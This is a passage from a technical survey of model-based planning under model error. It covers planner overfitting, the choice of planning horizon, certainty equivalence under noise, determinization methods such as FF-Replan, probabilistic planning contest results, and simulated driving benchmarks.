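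If a combination makes up 0.1 percent of the data and the policy spends 10 percent of its time there, the mismatch is at least 100. For the braking car it can be infinite, because the plan depends on full braking and a record of gentle driving contains none.

Some mismatch with the comparison policy is unavoidable, since the planner can't be expected to match a policy that operates where there are no data. Mismatch with the computed policy is more troublesome, because planning can increase it. The model's errors are large where data are few, and some of them make an action look better than it is. The planner selects actions with the best predicted outcomes, so it tends to choose those actions.

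For example, suppose a planner can choose a well-tested plan, whose cost the model correctly predicts as 9, or any of 100 untested plans whose true cost is 10. The model's predictions for the untested plans are right on average, but have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest predicted cost among the untested plans will be about 7.5, so the planner will almost certainly choose that plan over the tested one and incur a cost of 10. With 1,000 untested plans, the lowest prediction would be about 6.8, so a more thorough search tends to select a plan whose cost the model underestimates by more.

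*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calls this planner overfitting and proves a general limit on the loss it causes. Suppose the planner picks the policy with the highest estimated value from a given set, and the model's estimate for each policy in the set is off by at most g. The model may underestimate the best policy in the set by up to g and overestimate the chosen one by up to g, so the chosen policy is at most 2g worse than the best in the set. If a policy outside the set is better still, the planner also loses that difference. Shrinking the set can lower g, since fewer estimates have to be accurate, but it can also exclude good policies. This argument holds for any wrong model, including one of the wrong form.

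Better data can also reduce the mismatch. Spreading the data evenly over all combinations of state and action avoids gaps, but with 1,000 combinations the mismatch can still reach 1,000 for a policy that stays in one of them. Ross and Bagnell instead repeat the whole process. The planner computes a policy, the machine tries it, and the new data go into the next model. Half of each batch comes from the latest policy and half from a fixed source, such as an expert's demonstrations. If the planner chose a region because the model wrongly predicted good results there, the next batch contains data from that region.

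This procedure removes the computed policy's mismatch from the bound, leaving only the mismatch between the fixed source and the comparison policy. Either the method finds a good policy, or no model of the chosen form fits the combined data well. The procedure also did better than using a single batch of data in simulated helicopter tests. But the machine has to carry out some bad plans before they can be identified, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be in a car.

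### How far ahead to plan

Shortening the horizon also shrinks the set of policies. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) study planners that use a smaller discount factor γ than the task's true one in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They count the policies that could be optimal for some dynamics model, given fixed rewards. At γ = 0 there is only one, provided no two actions tie, because the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward whatever the model. As γ approaches 1, the count rises to almost every possible policy. For a problem with 10 states and two actions, it reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

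Their bound on the loss has two terms. If G is the true discount and the largest reward per step is 1, the first term is

(G − γ) / ((1 − G)(1 − γ)),

which is the price of shortsightedness. The second is the price of the wrong model. It grows with 1/(1 − γ)² and with the number of possible policies, and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. For G = 0.99, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 divides the second term by at least 25, but raises the first from 0 to 80, when the largest possible total reward is 100.

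Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 states and a true discount of 0.99. The planner learned each model from 5 to 50 recorded sequences of ten random actions. On average, the best discount for planning was below about 0.65, which corresponds to a horizon of less than three steps, compared with 100 for the true discount. The best discount rose with the amount of data. *POMRL* (2022) reports the same trend and finds that better prior knowledge of the dynamics lengthens the best horizon.

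The theorem predicts the direction of this effect much better than its size. When Arumugam and colleagues evaluated the bound for random problems of this kind, it was lowest at an intermediate γ only with between about 50,000 and 900,000 samples of every state-action pair. With fewer samples, it was lowest at γ = 0, which ignores the future altogether. When they repeated the experiment, intermediate values did best with as few as five recorded sequences. They also obtained almost the same benefit without shortening the horizon, by planning as if each action had some chance of being replaced by a random one, which makes it harder for a plan to depend on a precise mistake in the model.

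An engineer can choose γ by cross-validation. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, planned with a model built from two of them, and judged the policy on a model built from the third. The result was close to the best fixed γ for every amount of data. But their theorem and tests concern errors from limited data. If the form of the model is wrong, both models have the same fault, and cross-validation may not reveal it.

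For linear systems the answer looks different. Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter (2023), in *Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems*, consider an LQR planner with a horizon of N steps and a terminal value estimate, a penalty on the final predicted state that stands for all costs beyond the horizon. The planner works backwards from this estimate with the Riccati equation. In the simplest case of their analysis, each backward step shrinks the existing error by a factor r below 1 and adds a new error m due to the model. If the terminal estimate is wrong by p, the error that reaches the first action is at most proportional to

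r^(N−1)·p + m(1 + r + … + r^(N−2)).

This has the same form as the rollout bound, with an initial error added. As N grows, it approaches m/(1 − r). If p is larger than this limit, every extra step lowers the bound and the best horizon is unlimited, while if p is smaller, every extra step raises the bound and the best horizon is 1. In the full theorem, the errors shrink more slowly over the first few steps, so the bound can rise and then fall, but it is still lowest at either a horizon of 1 or an unlimited horizon.

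The one-state system with a true a of 1.2 shows both cases. The table gives the extra cost compared with the best controller.

| Horizon | a estimated at 1.0, no terminal value | a estimated at 1.0, exact terminal value | a estimated at 1.4, no terminal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | state diverges | 3.7% | state diverges |
| 2 | 26% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 7.3% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
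| Unlimited | 7.0% | 7.0% | 5.9% |

Without a terminal value, acting has no benefit within a horizon of 1, so a longer horizon helps even when the model is wrong. With an exact terminal value, each extra step replaces correct information with the model's errors. The last column is an exception to the rule, because a horizon of 2 is best. Overestimating *a* makes the planner act too strongly and a short horizon makes it act too weakly, so the two errors partly cancel. This cancellation can't appear in the theorem's upper bound, where errors only add up.

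Shi and colleagues also found such exceptions. They simulated 25 controllers for random systems with ten state variables and two inputs, and most did best with a horizon of 1 or with the longest. In the two exceptions they present, the best horizons were 2 and 3, with little advantage over a long one. Performance had settled for all 25 controllers once the horizon exceeded five steps, the number these systems need to reach any state, so an "unlimited" horizon need not be long in practice.

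Without a terminal value, Shi and colleagues' bound always favours a longer horizon, while Jiang and colleagues found that a shorter one often helped. The results rest on different assumptions. Shi and colleagues assume a model accurate enough for the controller to stabilize the real system, so errors at distant steps have little effect on the first action. Jiang and colleagues' bound does not include this decay in the effect of errors, and their planners had so little data that distant predictions were mostly noise. The performance loss from a short horizon also depends on the task. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify features of the rewards and dynamics that limit this loss when the model is accurate.

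Learned models of nonlinear systems can work best with an intermediate planning horizon. In *HaM-World* (2026), a planner with a learned model did best on four simulated control tasks when it looked 6 to 14 steps ahead. Extending the horizon from its usual 6 steps to 20 lowered the score on three of the tasks by 9 to 86 percent and took three to five times as much computation.

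## What a deterministic model leaves out

A deterministic model can get every average right and still mislead a planner, because it predicts one outcome when several are possible in the real system. How much this matters depends on how randomness enters the dynamics and the cost, and on whether the system can recover from bad outcomes.

### When ignoring noise costs nothing

For a linear system with a quadratic cost and no limits on its state or actions, the best policy is the same with and without noise, provided that the noise adds to the state, averages zero and is independent from step to step. Chuang, Danielson and Borrelli (2014), in *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems*, give a short proof that works backwards from the end of the horizon. Suppose the lowest cost from the next state x' is p(x')². Noise with mean zero adds p times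 its variance to the expected cost, whatever the action, so it doesn't change the best action. That action is proportional to the present state x, so the lowest cost from x is again quadratic, plus a constant, and the same argument applies one step earlier. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the noise distribution. If the noise has a known nonzero mean, the planner only has to add that mean to its model.

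The result applies to policies that respond to each new state. If a machine carried out 20 precomputed actions without observing the state, the effects of the noise would build up. The deterministic model also predicts the wrong cost, even when it leads to the right action. For the one-state system x' = 1.2x + u with noise of variance 1, it predicts no further cost at the target, but the actual cost is 1.95 per step on average. This error could lead a planner to decide wrongly whether the system is worth running at all.

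### Limits, uneven noise and lopsided costs

Planning with a deterministic model can be unsafe when there is a safety limit, because the optimal plan often runs right along the limit. Suppose a drone has to stay out of a zone beside a wall, and the shortest path follows the edge of the zone. This path is safe in the deterministic model, so the planner has no reason to leave a margin. If gusts shift the real drone sideways by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 cm, it is inside the zone about half the time. With a 20 cm margin, it enters the zone on 2.3 percent of steps, and the chance of at least one violation over 100 steps with independent gusts is still 90 percent. A 30 cm margin lowers that chance to 13 percent.

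Limits can change the best action even if the planner leaves enough room for every possible disturbance. In LQR, noise adds p times its variance to the expected cost, and p is the same everywhere. With limits, the cost still to come consists of several quadratic pieces with different curvatures, so noise adds more to the expected cost in some regions, and the best action may be to steer away from them. Chuang and colleagues give an algorithm that finds states where ignoring the noise in the cost remains optimal. These are roughly the states from which no disturbance can carry the system into a different piece. For a building heated and cooled through its concrete slabs, they covered the whole operating range.

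Noise that scales with the action, by contrast, can change the best gain. Suppose an unreliable actuator in the one-state system gives the command u the effect (1 + sw)u, where w has mean 0 and variance 1. The average effect is still u, so a deterministic planner keeps its gain of 0.79. But a stronger action now brings more noise, so the best gain is below 0.79. The table gives the expected total cost from x = 1 with no other noise.

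| Spread s | Best gain | Cost with the best gain | Cost with gain 0.79 | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 2.37 | 2.41 | 1.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 4.73 | 7.95 | 68% |
| 1.2 | 0.47 | 8.19 | infinite | – |

The deterministic planner does well until the actuator is very erratic. At a spread of 1.2, its policy makes the mean square of the state grow without limit, although a gentler policy would still control the system. Above a spread of about 1.51, no policy can control it. *Multi-Objective Optimal Control with Arbitrary Additive and Multiplicative Noise* (2014) derives a general test for whether any controller can keep the mean square under control in linear systems of this kind.

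When outcomes vary and errors in one direction carry a larger penalty, the best target shifts in the other direction. Suppose a train should stop at a mark, with a penalty of 1 for each metre short and 9 for each metre past it. The actual stopping point is normally distributed around the intended one, with a standard deviation of 1 m. A deterministic planner aims at the mark and incurs an average penalty of 4.0. Aiming 1.28 m short reduces this to 1.8. At that point the train overshoots one time in ten, and aiming slightly shorter would add as much expected penalty for stopping short as it would remove for overshooting.

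### Small noise in nonlinear systems

Nonlinear dynamics also break the exact result, but the loss can be tiny if the noise is small. In *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty*, Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024) studied a planner that replans at every step using a model that is exact except for leaving out the noise. If the dynamics and cost are smooth and there are no constraints, the suboptimality gap grows with the fourth power of the noise level σ, which is comparable to a standard deviation. For small noise, halving σ divides the gap by about 16.

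The noise averages zero, so its first-order effects cancel and the best action shifts only in proportion to σ². As in LQR, the extra cost grows with the square of the error in the action, so it is proportional to σ⁴. The unreliable actuator follows the same pattern: reducing its spread from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the extra cost by a factor of 21, and halving it again cuts the extra cost by a factor of 17.

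The theorem describes how the gap grows for small noise, but not how large the gap is or at what noise level the law stops holding. Messerer and colleagues looked for that level in a simulated one-state system that moves away from its target ever faster unless the controller intervenes. At each of ten steps, the noise was either +σ or −σ with equal probability. This gave 1,024 possible futures, few enough to compute the best policy and compare it with the deterministic planner's. They also added a steep penalty for letting the state fall below −0.1. The gap followed the fourth-power law up to a σ of about 0.1. Above that, the law failed for starting points further from the target, because the noise began to push the state into the region where the penalty rises sharply. They conclude that planners that account for noise can do much better only if there are large disturbances or constraints.

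Noise in the sensors raises a different problem, because the planner has to act on an estimate of the state. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, bound the loss from treating that estimate as exact. Their planner keeps the randomness of the dynamics in its model and computes the best policy for a fully visible state, then applies that policy to the estimate. Their result therefore does not cover a planner that drops the noise from its dynamics model. If each sensor reading is within r of the true state and the planner uses the latest reading as its estimate, the suboptimality gap is at most

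2Kr.

The constant K adds up, over the remaining steps, how sharply the cost and the dynamics can change with the state. The bound is linear in r, so for small errors it is weaker than a fourth-power law. But it requires only that small changes in the state have limited effects, so it also applies to costs with kinks.

If the sensor is sometimes much worse, the average error limit replaces r. For a sensor that is accurate to 0.1 m on 95 percent of readings and to 2 m on the rest, this average is 0.195 m, so the rare bad readings nearly double the bound. Bozkurt and colleagues also treat an unknown model parameter as an unmeasured part of the state, so the bound applies to planning with an estimated model, which is certainty equivalence in its usual sense. The bound also holds for nonlinear systems.

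A planner that treats its estimate as certain never spends time or other resources to get information. Suppose a driver thinks a bridge is open with 70 percent probability. Driving to a closed bridge wastes 10 minutes, a detour takes 4 minutes longer than the bridge, and a phone call to check takes 1 minute. Treating the bridge as open adds 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes on average. Calling first adds only 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2 minutes, but in a model where the driver already knows whether the bridge is open, the call just adds a minute. Bozkurt and colleagues give this kind of choice as one for which certainty equivalence is unsuitable.

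### Replacing chance with a fixed outcome

In many planning problems an action has a few distinct outcomes that can't be usefully averaged, such as a robot hand gripping a block or dropping it. Planners can use determinization, which replaces each such action with actions that each have a single outcome. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that does this and passes the result to a fast deterministic planner. The program follows the plan until something unexpected happens, then plans again from the new state. It won a 2004 contest for probabilistic planners, although it ignores all probabilities once it has built its deterministic model.

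The version that won keeps only the most likely outcome of each action, which can make the model too optimistic or too pessimistic. An action that kills the user 40 percent of the time is safe in the model. A stiff door that opens on 40 percent of attempts never opens in the model, so the planner may find no route through it, although a few tries would probably open it.

A later version turns every possible outcome into a separate action and lets the planner choose among them. This solves the problem of the stiff door, because the planner can choose the action "the door opens". Any plan it finds also has some chance of reaching the goal. But because the planner chooses the outcome, a high risk of disaster doesn't count against an action that also has one good outcome.

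One remedy is to give each outcome a cost equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. The lowest-cost plan is then the single sequence of actions and outcomes with the highest probability of reaching the goal. This still ignores the other outcomes through which the same actions could succeed. Suppose one action reaches the goal with 50 percent probability through a single outcome, and another has five outcomes with a probability of 18 percent each, all of which lead to the goal. The planner picks the first action because 50 is greater than 18, although the second succeeds 90 percent of the time. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) shows that searching for the best single combination of actions and outcomes is adequate only when the dynamics have little randomness. In its analysis, choosing a fixed sequence of actions by its average over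 all outcomes ranks higher, but still below true planning, which allows later actions to depend on what has happened.

Hindsight optimization keeps the outcome probabilities by sampling. *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008) adapted it from online scheduling to planning problems with a goal. The planner draws many possible futures, each fixing how every action would turn out at every step. For each candidate first action, it solves each future as a deterministic problem and averages the results. Common outcomes appear in more of the futures than rare ones, so the planner no longer treats them as equal.

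The method is still too optimistic, because the planner chooses actions in each sampled future using information about how that future turns out. Suppose someone can escape from a roof by a ladder that holds 90 percent of the time, or walk to a row of ten drainpipes, each of which independently has a 50 percent chance of holding. Nobody can tell a good pipe from a bad one, and a bad one is fatal. In 99.9 percent of the sampled futures at least one pipe holds, and the planner picks that pipe. It therefore rates the pipes above the ladder, although a person who chose the pipes would survive only half the time. More samples don't help, because the planner would still use information in each one that the person won't have.

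### The climber and the gambler

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, use a small problem to distinguish these methods. A climber is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen. If the climber calls for help, someone will certainly put it back. Climbing down without it carries a 40 percent risk of a fatal fall, so the climber should call.

A planner that keeps only each action's most likely outcome treats the descent as always safe, although the chance of a safe descent is 60 percent. In its model both options always succeed, and climbing takes fewer actions than calling and then using the ladder, so it climbs. A planner that can pick any outcome also climbs if it minimizes the number of actions, because it picks the safe descent. It correctly calls if it penalizes each outcome by the negative log of its probability. Calling has a certain outcome and no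 penalty, while the safe descent has a penalty of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. Hindsight optimization also calls if it ranks actions by their chance of success, since the climb fails in about 40 percent of the sampled futures and the call in none.

Replanning cannot help a planner that chooses to climb, because a new plan would be needed only if the descent failed, and the planner would not survive that.

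The same optimism can appear when nobody has simplified the model. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a choice between a risky action with a reward of +10 or −10 and a safer one with a reward of 6 or 4, where each action's two outcomes are equally likely. The safer action is better both on average (5 against 0) and in the worst case (4 against −10).

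Their example concerns planners that learn from recorded sequences of states, actions and rewards. One such planner, the Trajectory Transformer, extends several predicted sequences at a time and keeps those with the highest total reward. Even if the model predicts all four outcomes correctly, the search keeps the sequence that ends in +10 and chooses the risky action, because it treats the outcome as something it can select. The Decision Transformer looks for the action most likely to produce a given target reward. If the target is the highest reward in its data, only the risky action can reach it. A more accurate model would not help in either case. In simulated driving tests, Villaflor and colleagues instead trained separate models for the vehicle's behaviour and for the responses of its surroundings, so that their planner could choose the behaviour that does best under the worst predicted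 response.

### When replanning is enough

Replanning makes up for the missing outcomes if the machine can easily undo them. In a common test problem, a robot stacks blocks and sometimes drops one on the table. The deterministic model leaves out the drops, but after each one the planner only has to add another attempt to pick up the block. If 75 percent of attempts succeed, the robot needs 1.33 attempts per block on average, rather than the one attempt the model predicts. The planned stacking order may still be the best one.

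Even a reversible error can make the deterministic plan a poor choice if recovery is slow. Suppose a short route takes 10 steps but has a 10 percent chance of a slip that adds 100 steps, while a safe route takes 15. A planner that ignores slips takes the short route. It reaches the goal eventually, but needs at least 20 steps on average.

Dead ends are more serious. Little and Thiébaux set out conditions that make a problem "probabilistically interesting", meaning that determinization loses information a planner needs. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, a summary of their work, explains the conditions informally. The problem must have more than one path to the goal, and the planner's choice of action, rather than luck alone, must affect which path it takes. The problem must also have a dead end that is avoidable in a non-trivial way, which means that at some point on the way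 to the goal, two actions both have a chance of success, but one is more likely to end in the dead end. The climber's problem meets all these conditions, but the block-stacking problem doesn't because it has no dead ends.

Planning with probabilities has no advantage when there is no choice to make. If the climber had nobody to call and had to get down, the 40 percent risk would be the same for every planner that found the way down. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, note that unavoidable dead ends are common where actions may fail or resources are limited. In such problems no policy is certain to reach the goal, so the expected cost of reaching it is infinite for every policy and can't be used to compare them. A planner can instead look for the policy with the highest probability of success, but this requires the probabilities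 that simple determinization discards.

A deadline can also make a recoverable error permanent. Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux's *Probabilistic Temporal Planning* lists lost opportunities among the drawbacks of replanning, along with processing power, safety and dead ends. For example, a rover delayed by wheel slip can replan, but the new plan may come too late for a measurement due before half past two.

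A deterministic model can sometimes handle dead ends if its designer chooses the right outcome to keep. *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2017) discusses a problem in which a car crosses a triangular road network and may get a flat tyre after every move. Only one route has a spare tyre at every stop. A planner that assumes no flats can take a shorter route and get stranded. If each move carried a 20 percent risk of a flat, the car would have only a 33 percent chance of making five moves without one. A planner that assumes a flat after every move has to take the route with the spares, which is the best policy for the real problem whatever the size of the network. However, assuming the worst outcome would leave a climber who cannot call for help without a plan, because every descent in the model would end in a fall.

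Pineda and Zilberstein therefore also allow a planner to prepare for a limited number of exceptions. The model includes the less expected outcomes until k of them have occurred, and after that each action has only its chosen outcome. With k = 0 this is ordinary determinization. With k = 1 the climber's planner takes the fatal fall into account and calls for help. A larger k usually requires more computation, and Pineda and Zilberstein point out that it can make the plan worse in some problems. They also point out that little can be guaranteed about the quality of plans from almost any replanning method.

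## Simulation experiments in planning contests, driving and flight

Theorems guarantee little about replanning with a deterministic model, so researchers have mostly judged it by simulation. A planner's success rate over many simulated attempts shows how much leaving outcomes out of the model hurts its performance, at least on the problems the experimenters chose. The choice of problems mattered a great deal in the first contests for probabilistic planners.

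### A contest that suited replanning

FF-Replan won the first of these contests, in 2004. Each planner sent its actions over the internet to a server that simulated the problem, drawing each outcome at random and returning the new state. Planners had 15 minutes for 30 attempts at each problem. The organisers, Younes, Littman and colleagues, report in *The First Probabilistic Track of IPC* (2005) that seven teams entered ten planners.

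Of the 20 problems in the main ranking, 14 involved stacking blocks or delivering boxes. Actions sometimes failed in these problems, for example when a truck arrived in the wrong city, but no failure was permanent. FF-Replan's model kept only each action's most likely outcome, which was the intended one, so it usually led to a sensible plan, and replanning dealt with the failures. The program reached the goal on all 30 attempts in 12 of the 14 problems. It never reached the goal in the other two, and Yoon and colleagues attribute this mainly to its deterministic planner taking too long.

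The other six problems were harder for the planner. The table gives the number of successes in 30 attempts. After the contest, Yoon and colleagues tested the all-outcomes version, which lets the planner choose any possible outcome.

| Problem | Winning version (most likely outcome) | All-outcomes version | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding blocks | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Flat tyres, no rescue | 7 | 7 | 16 |
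| Towers of Hanoi with dropped discs | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Filing | 14 | 29 | 30 |
| Flat tyres, costly rescue | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Air travel | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The first three problems have dead ends. On these, the winning version succeeded in 10 of 90 attempts and the all-outcomes version in 23.

In the flat-tyre problem without rescue, each move carries a 15 percent risk of a flat, and a car without a spare is then stuck. The shortest route takes nine moves, so the organisers calculated that a planner that ignores flats would succeed with a probability of 0.85⁹, or 23 percent. They calculated that the best plan, which makes detours to collect spare tyres, would succeed just over 57 percent of the time. Both versions of FF-Replan reached the goal on 7 of 30 attempts, which is 23 percent. The best of the other planners succeeded 53 percent of the time. The table leaves out one entrant that succeeded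 every time, because a bug in the server had let it use actions that should have been unavailable.

In the Towers of Hanoi problem, a planner moves five discs between pegs, one or two at a time, and may permanently lose a disc at each move. Single moves are safer until the largest disc is in place, but after that three double moves are more likely to succeed than fifteen single ones. A planner that switches to double moves at that point succeeds 62 percent of the time, while one that always makes double moves succeeds 37 percent of the time. The all-outcomes version succeeded on 11 of 30 attempts, or 37 percent. Always making single moves would give 39 percent, so 30 attempts are too few to tell which strategy it used. A planner that merely ignored the risk of a drop should have succeeded about 11 times, so ignoring that risk does not by itself explain the winning version's score of zero.

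The air travel problem shows the opposite error. Each attempt to finish boarding a passenger works only one time in 20, so the most likely outcome is that nothing happens. The winning version's model includes only that outcome, so nobody ever boards in it, and the program found no plan. The all-outcomes version repeated the action until it worked. The organisers later said that this problem posed no real challenge, because they had forgotten to penalise planners for repeated attempts.

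Success counts can mislead in other ways. In the filing problem, the winning version's 14 successes took an average of a minute each, so it probably failed the rest because it ran out of time. In the tyre problem with rescue, calling for help subtracts as many points as reaching the goal adds. Planners that relied on it always reached the goal but ended with a negative score. When the organisers ranked the planners on these six problems alone, at least four did better than FF-Replan.

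### Best in five of nine domains

The 2006 contest had nine domains with 15 problems each, and again allowed 30 attempts per problem. *Results of Probabilistic Track in the 5th International Planning Competition* (Bonet and Givan, 2006) lists four competing teams. FF-Replan did not compete, but Yoon and colleagues, who included Givan, ran both versions of it on the same problems. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

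| Domain | Dead ends | All-outcomes version | Most-likely version | Best official entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | no | 86 | 77 | 100 |
| Elevators | no | 93 | 93 | 100 |
| Random | no | 100 | 73 | 65 |
| Zeno (air travel) | no | 100 | 7 | 27 |
| Exploding blocks | yes | 52 | 52 | 43 |
| Drive | yes | 71 | 0 | 56 |
| Pitchcatch | yes | 54 | 0 | 23 |
| Schedule | yes | 51 | 0 | 54 |
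| Tireworld | yes | 82 | 69 | 91 |

The all-outcomes version was best in five domains and second in the other four. It averaged 77 percent over the nine, while the official winner, FPG, averaged 54 percent. The version that had won in 2004 would have averaged 41 percent. Both versions ignore probabilities, so much of the improvement came from keeping the less likely outcomes in the model.

Three of the five wins were in domains with dead ends, where a replanner would be expected to do badly. Yoon and colleagues give several reasons for these wins. The rival planners modelled the probabilities but often lacked the computing power to solve the larger problems. The exploding blocks were also less dangerous than in 2004, because destroying the table no longer ended the attempt. In many tyre problems the choice of route hardly mattered, and in some of the others FF-Replan seems to have been lucky.

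A success rate also doesn't measure how many actions a plan takes. In Pitchcatch, which involves catching balls of the right type, FF-Replan took 588 actions per successful attempt and FPG took 20. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the two programs succeeded on different sets of attempts.

### Did the contests test uncertainty?

Critics of these results had a strong case, which FF-Replan's own developers largely accepted. Most of the 2004 problems had no avoidable dead ends, which Little and Thiébaux require for a problem to count as probabilistically interesting. Yoon and colleagues wrote that their program scored well because most contest problems did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. They suggested that organisers use a replanner when designing future problems, to make sure it did badly on some of them. The 2004 organisers likewise attributed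 the win to the blocks and boxes problems.

But no planner that reasoned about probabilities solved the exploding-blocks problem of 2004 in 30 attempts, while the two versions of FF-Replan solved it three and five times. A correct model helps a planner little if the planner cannot search it in the time available. Because FF-Replan's model was less accurate but faster to search, the contest scores cannot be used to separate the effect of the model from that of the search.

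A smaller experiment comes closer to separating them. Yoon and colleagues built a prototype that simulates each possible first action several times with the true probabilities, lets FF-Replan choose all the later actions, and averages the resulting plan lengths. On the 2006 exploding blocks problems, it did significantly better than plain FF-Replan. Both used the same deterministic planner, so the lost outcomes had been causing some of FF-Replan's failures even on the easier problems. The extra simulations take more computing time.

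Geißer, Speck and Keller (2019) write in *An Analysis of the Probabilistic Track of the IPC 2018* that organisers of later contests responded to the dominance of determinization by choosing probabilistically interesting problems. The program PROST, which won in 2011 and 2014, samples outcomes with their real probabilities and gradually builds a tree of possible futures. But it still uses a determinized model to first estimate how good each action is, then corrects that estimate through sampling. PROST-DD, the winner in 2018, does the same with a model that drops outcomes below a set probability, 50 percent in one version and 10 percent in another.

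Determinization works better in some problems than in others, even as a first estimate. In one 2018 domain, the planner sends rangers to protect a wildlife reserve from poachers, who remember where the rangers have been. Geißer and colleagues report that policies based on determinization are informative when the poachers have short memories, but get worse quickly as the memories lengthen.

### Following a car that may brake

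Driving is a more practical test of planning for favourable outcomes. Villaflor and colleagues simulated a car that follows another along a straight road for 10 seconds. Half the time, the lead car brakes hard at the last possible moment to stop just before the 70 m mark. Otherwise it speeds up to the limit of 10 m/s. Nothing indicates in advance which will happen, and the following car can change its speed by only 1 m/s each second. From full speed it needs 50 m to stop, so it has to leave a gap before the lead car brakes. It earns points for distance travelled and loses 100 points for a crash.

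All the methods learned from about 100,000 steps recorded from simulated drivers, some cautious and some reckless. The table gives averages over three training runs with 100 trials each.

| Method | Trials without a crash | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the recorded drivers | 100% | 58.0 |
| Decision Transformer, highest recorded score as target | 50% | 28.5 |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 100% | 73.4 |
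| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 100% | 58.8 |
| Trajectory Transformer, aggressive search | 91.7% | 67.3 |
| Worst-case search | 100% | 78.5 |
| Best of the recorded drivers | 100% | 78.6 |

The Decision Transformer is a policy rather than a planner, because it uses a target score to choose an action without predicting what will happen. When the target was the highest score in the data, it crashed every time the lead car braked. A lower target made it safe, but Villaflor and colleagues could find a good one only by tuning, and they considered the best value quite arbitrary.

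The Trajectory Transformer does plan with a model, and it crashed much less often. Its default search discards improbable continuations so strictly that it does little more than imitate the recorded drivers. With a looser filter, it found, and sometimes chose, futures in which both cars kept going at full speed, and it crashed in 8 percent of all trials, or about one in six of those where the lead car braked. The default search is therefore safe because it stays close to the data, but it scores 20 points less than the best recorded driver.

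Worst-case search avoided the crashes without losing distance. Its two models reduce the car's possible behaviours and the traffic's possible responses to at most 16 each, so the planner can roll out all combinations, at most 256, and choose the behaviour whose worst result is best. This task suits the method well, because the bad outcome is common and the penalty is about as large as the reward for a whole trip. The method ignores how likely the worst outcome is, so the planner would follow just as cautiously if the lead car braked on only one trip in a thousand, as long as the model still included that possibility.

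Villaflor and colleagues also ran two benchmarks in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator. In the NoCrash benchmark, the methods learned from traffic in one town and drove 25 routes in another. Worst-case search completed 96.3 percent of its trips, imitation 95.3 percent, the Decision Transformer with the highest target 92.0 percent, and the Trajectory Transformer 89.0 percent. Implicit Q-Learning has no dynamics model and estimates the long-term value of each action directly from the recorded data. It completed 99.0 percent, more than the other four, and also drove faster. Villaflor and colleagues attribute this to its conservative value estimates and suggest adding something similar to their planner.

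The order changed on the Leaderboard benchmark, which includes lane changes and both city streets and highways. A Decision Transformer with a tuned target scored 70.4, worst-case search 68.5, Implicit Q-Learning 66.5 and the Trajectory Transformer 55.7. Scores varied by several points or more between the three training runs, so the differences among the top three don't reliably show which method is better.

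The CARLA results are weaker evidence about optimism than those from the braking task. On the Leaderboard routes, the Decision Transformer with the highest target had 1.7 collisions per kilometre and worst-case search had 1.9, although an optimistic policy should crash more. The variation between runs was large enough to hide a real difference in either direction. Worst-case search and the Trajectory Transformer also use different models, so the gap between their scores may not come from the search alone. The simulator gave every method the exact positions of nearby vehicles and the state of the traffic lights, which a real car must estimate from its sensors.

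### Off-road driving with an uncertain map

In off-road driving, the sensors can be the main source of uncertainty. In *Multi-Sample Long Range Path Planning under Sensing Uncertainty for Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, Schmittle, Baijal and colleagues (2024) used 83 maps of desert and 51 of forest, each 100 m square. The maps came from RACER, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA in which vehicles cross rough country using only their own sensors and computers. A simulated vehicle sensed the 50 by 50 m area around it, less reliably at greater distances. It correctly classified 96 percent of the points in view as free or blocked at the lowest noise level, and 61 percent at the highest.

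A planner can determinize this problem by picking one definite map and planning as if it were true. The vehicle may then hit a real obstacle that the map omits, and it takes a detour around any obstacle that the map wrongly includes. One of the tested planners draws a single map at random at every step, according to how probable each map is given the observations so far. In one example, a gap that the other planners went through was closed on the drawn map, so the vehicle took a longer route. When noise was high, successive maps also differed, and the vehicle kept turning back and changing direction.

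Sampling more maps helps only if the planner uses them well. Another planner, Sampled A*, finds the best route on each of 100 maps and follows the one that overlaps most with the rest. At high noise the routes had little in common, so its choice was close to random. It also ignored the penalty for collisions and had many of them. Adding maps at high noise made its results worse, because the extra maps produced more routes that led through obstacles.

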